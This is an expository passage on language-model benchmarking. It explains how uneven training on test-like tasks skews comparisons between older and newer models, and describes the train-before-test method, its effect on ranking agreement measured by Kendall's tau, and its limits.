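Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems from two public collections for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and some older models rose from chance accuracy to well above it. After this fine-tuning, $\theta$ was small and no longer statistically significant on either benchmark.

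### Recreating the newer models' lead

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that newer models outperformed older ones because they had received more training on the tasks. To test this, they fine-tuned copies of some older models on the task data for one pass and compared them with the unchanged originals. The copies led the originals by slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups further on the same data, and the lead disappeared. This also showed that this correction can remove an advantage when its cause is known.

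Another experiment changed the format of the questions. ARC-Challenge and the common-sense test HellaSwag normally use the cloze method, in which the prompt doesn't list the answers. Newer models had no significant lead with this method. When the researchers listed the answers with letters, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers used the cloze method there.

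The newer models' lead on ARC-Challenge depends on whether the answers have letters, so memorised MMLU questions can't explain it. These models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions by letter, and didn't necessarily know more about the subjects. Fine-tuning on the multiple-choice questions collected for MMLU also removed the lead on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, so the fine-tuning data don't have to match the benchmark closely.

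The correction changed which models looked best. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved 21. As released, the Pythia models all scored at about chance on MMLU, while Qwen 1.5 seemed to make much better use of its compute. After fine-tuning, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 followed nearly the same trend of score against compute. Pythia's pre-training text probably contained few test-like questions, so its low scores reflected a lack of practice with them more than a limit on what it could learn.

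Unequal practice also affects claims that an ability appears suddenly once models reach a certain size. Before fine-tuning, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about $10^{22}$ operations of training compute, the amount used for Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they did so at about $6 \times 10^{20}$, the amount used for Pythia 410M. As in Gu and colleagues' tests of weak models, a score at chance may mean only that the model can't yet use the test's format.

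The format explanation works better for MMLU than for GSM8K. Practice at answering by letter teaches no law or history, so it is reasonable to remove its effect. But 600,000 maths problems can teach a model mathematics, which is what GSM8K is meant to measure. A newer model with a 19-point lead was better at school maths when its developer released it. The correction suggests that an older model could have caught up if given the same practice.

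### Train-before-test

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) develops this correction into a general method. Zhang and colleagues call the usual practice of testing a model as released direct evaluation. In train-before-test, researchers give every model the same fine-tuning on a benchmark's training set and then test it. Devlin and colleagues tested BERT in much the same way, but to get the best score rather than to compare models after equal preparation.

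In one study, researchers compared prompting with fine-tuning on 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion weights, using 24 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark and tested the resulting 1,464 models zero-shot. They then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

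Their measure of agreement was Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of models and checks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Suppose one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. The rankings match on two pairs (A above B and A above C) and differ on the third (B and C), so $\tau = (2 - 1)/3 \approx 0.33$. Identical rankings give $\tau = 1$, and reversed rankings give $\tau = -1$.

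The average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52 with direct evaluation and 0.76 with train-before-test, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, this means that the extra training halved the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in opposite orders, from about 24% to about 12%.

Even benchmarks of the same skill ranked models differently under direct evaluation. The average tau between the two maths benchmarks was 0.55, and train-before-test raised it to 0.84. Natural Questions, the set of search-engine queries, changed most visibly. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Under direct evaluation it ranked Qwen1.5-14B about 50th of the 61 models, just below Pythia-410M, which has about a thirtieth of the weights. After fine-tuning, Qwen1.5-14B was about 14th and Pythia-410M about 58th. Natural Questions is one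 of two benchmarks in the study where the model must write its answer, so Qwen may have given many correct answers in a form that the scoring didn't accept.

When models are evaluated directly, a lead on one benchmark is a fairly weak sign of a lead on another. After equal fine-tuning, a lead is more likely to generalise to other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the differences between models after such fine-tuning reflect a single underlying factor, which accounts for 86% of the variation in scores and rises with pre-training compute.

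Because the rankings are linked to compute, they could agree without measuring finer differences between models. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion weights, and a ranking by size alone would be the same on every benchmark. Train-before-test may therefore be less useful for choosing between two models of similar size and training. The choice of benchmarks may also have increased the agreement, since the researchers left out six on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve.

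One result suggests that fine-tuning alone doesn't create the agreement. Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. For base models, this ranking before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average tau of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51.

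Train-before-test also brings back the problem that Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid. One of the 24 benchmarks is MNLI, which has annotation artifacts, and fine-tuning on its training set gives every model the same opportunity to learn them. The comparison between models is fair, but a high score still wouldn't show that a model can do the task without the artifacts.

### Present performance and potential

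Direct evaluation measures how well a model performs as released. Train-before-test gives every model equal fine-tuning before scoring it, to measure what Zhang and colleagues call its potential. Suppose model X scores 70% on a test of medical questions as released and 75% after fine-tuning, while model Y goes from 55% to 80%. X is the better choice for a doctor who wants to type questions into a model as released, and Y is the better choice for a hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own data.

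Most people use models as released, so direct evaluation is the more relevant test for them. If a developer has trained a model extensively on a common task, its users benefit from that training, and a test that cancels it out would hide a real advantage. In the 2025 version of their paper, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt recommended making train-before-test a default part of benchmarking, but said it wasn't meant to replace direct evaluation. In the 2026 version, they described it as a complement.

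A model's measured potential also depends on how much fine-tuning the researcher provides. A small amount may not be enough for less practised models to catch up, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that it generally took a lot to even out the differences. With that much fine-tuning, the result reflects less of what the original developer's training achieved and more of how well the model learns from the researcher's data.

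The method also has practical limits. It needs training data for the task, which many recent benchmarks don't supply, and either the model's weights or a fine-tuning service from its developer. It also takes far more computing time per benchmark than prompting. Zhang and colleagues reply that researchers could run fewer benchmarks, because the method makes model rankings more consistent across benchmarks.

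Both studies cover only models with downloadable weights, up to 70 billion parameters in one and 14 billion in the other, and none of the models is close to the current state of the art. It is unclear whether equal fine-tuning would bring the scores of today's leading models closer together in the same way. Their developers have already trained them extensively on many kinds of task, so a little more practice might change less. Where training data is missing, researchers can generate practice questions, as Dekoninck and colleagues did for their maths benchmarks. But outside researchers don't have access to the leading models' weights, so they can't fine-tune those models unless the developers agree.
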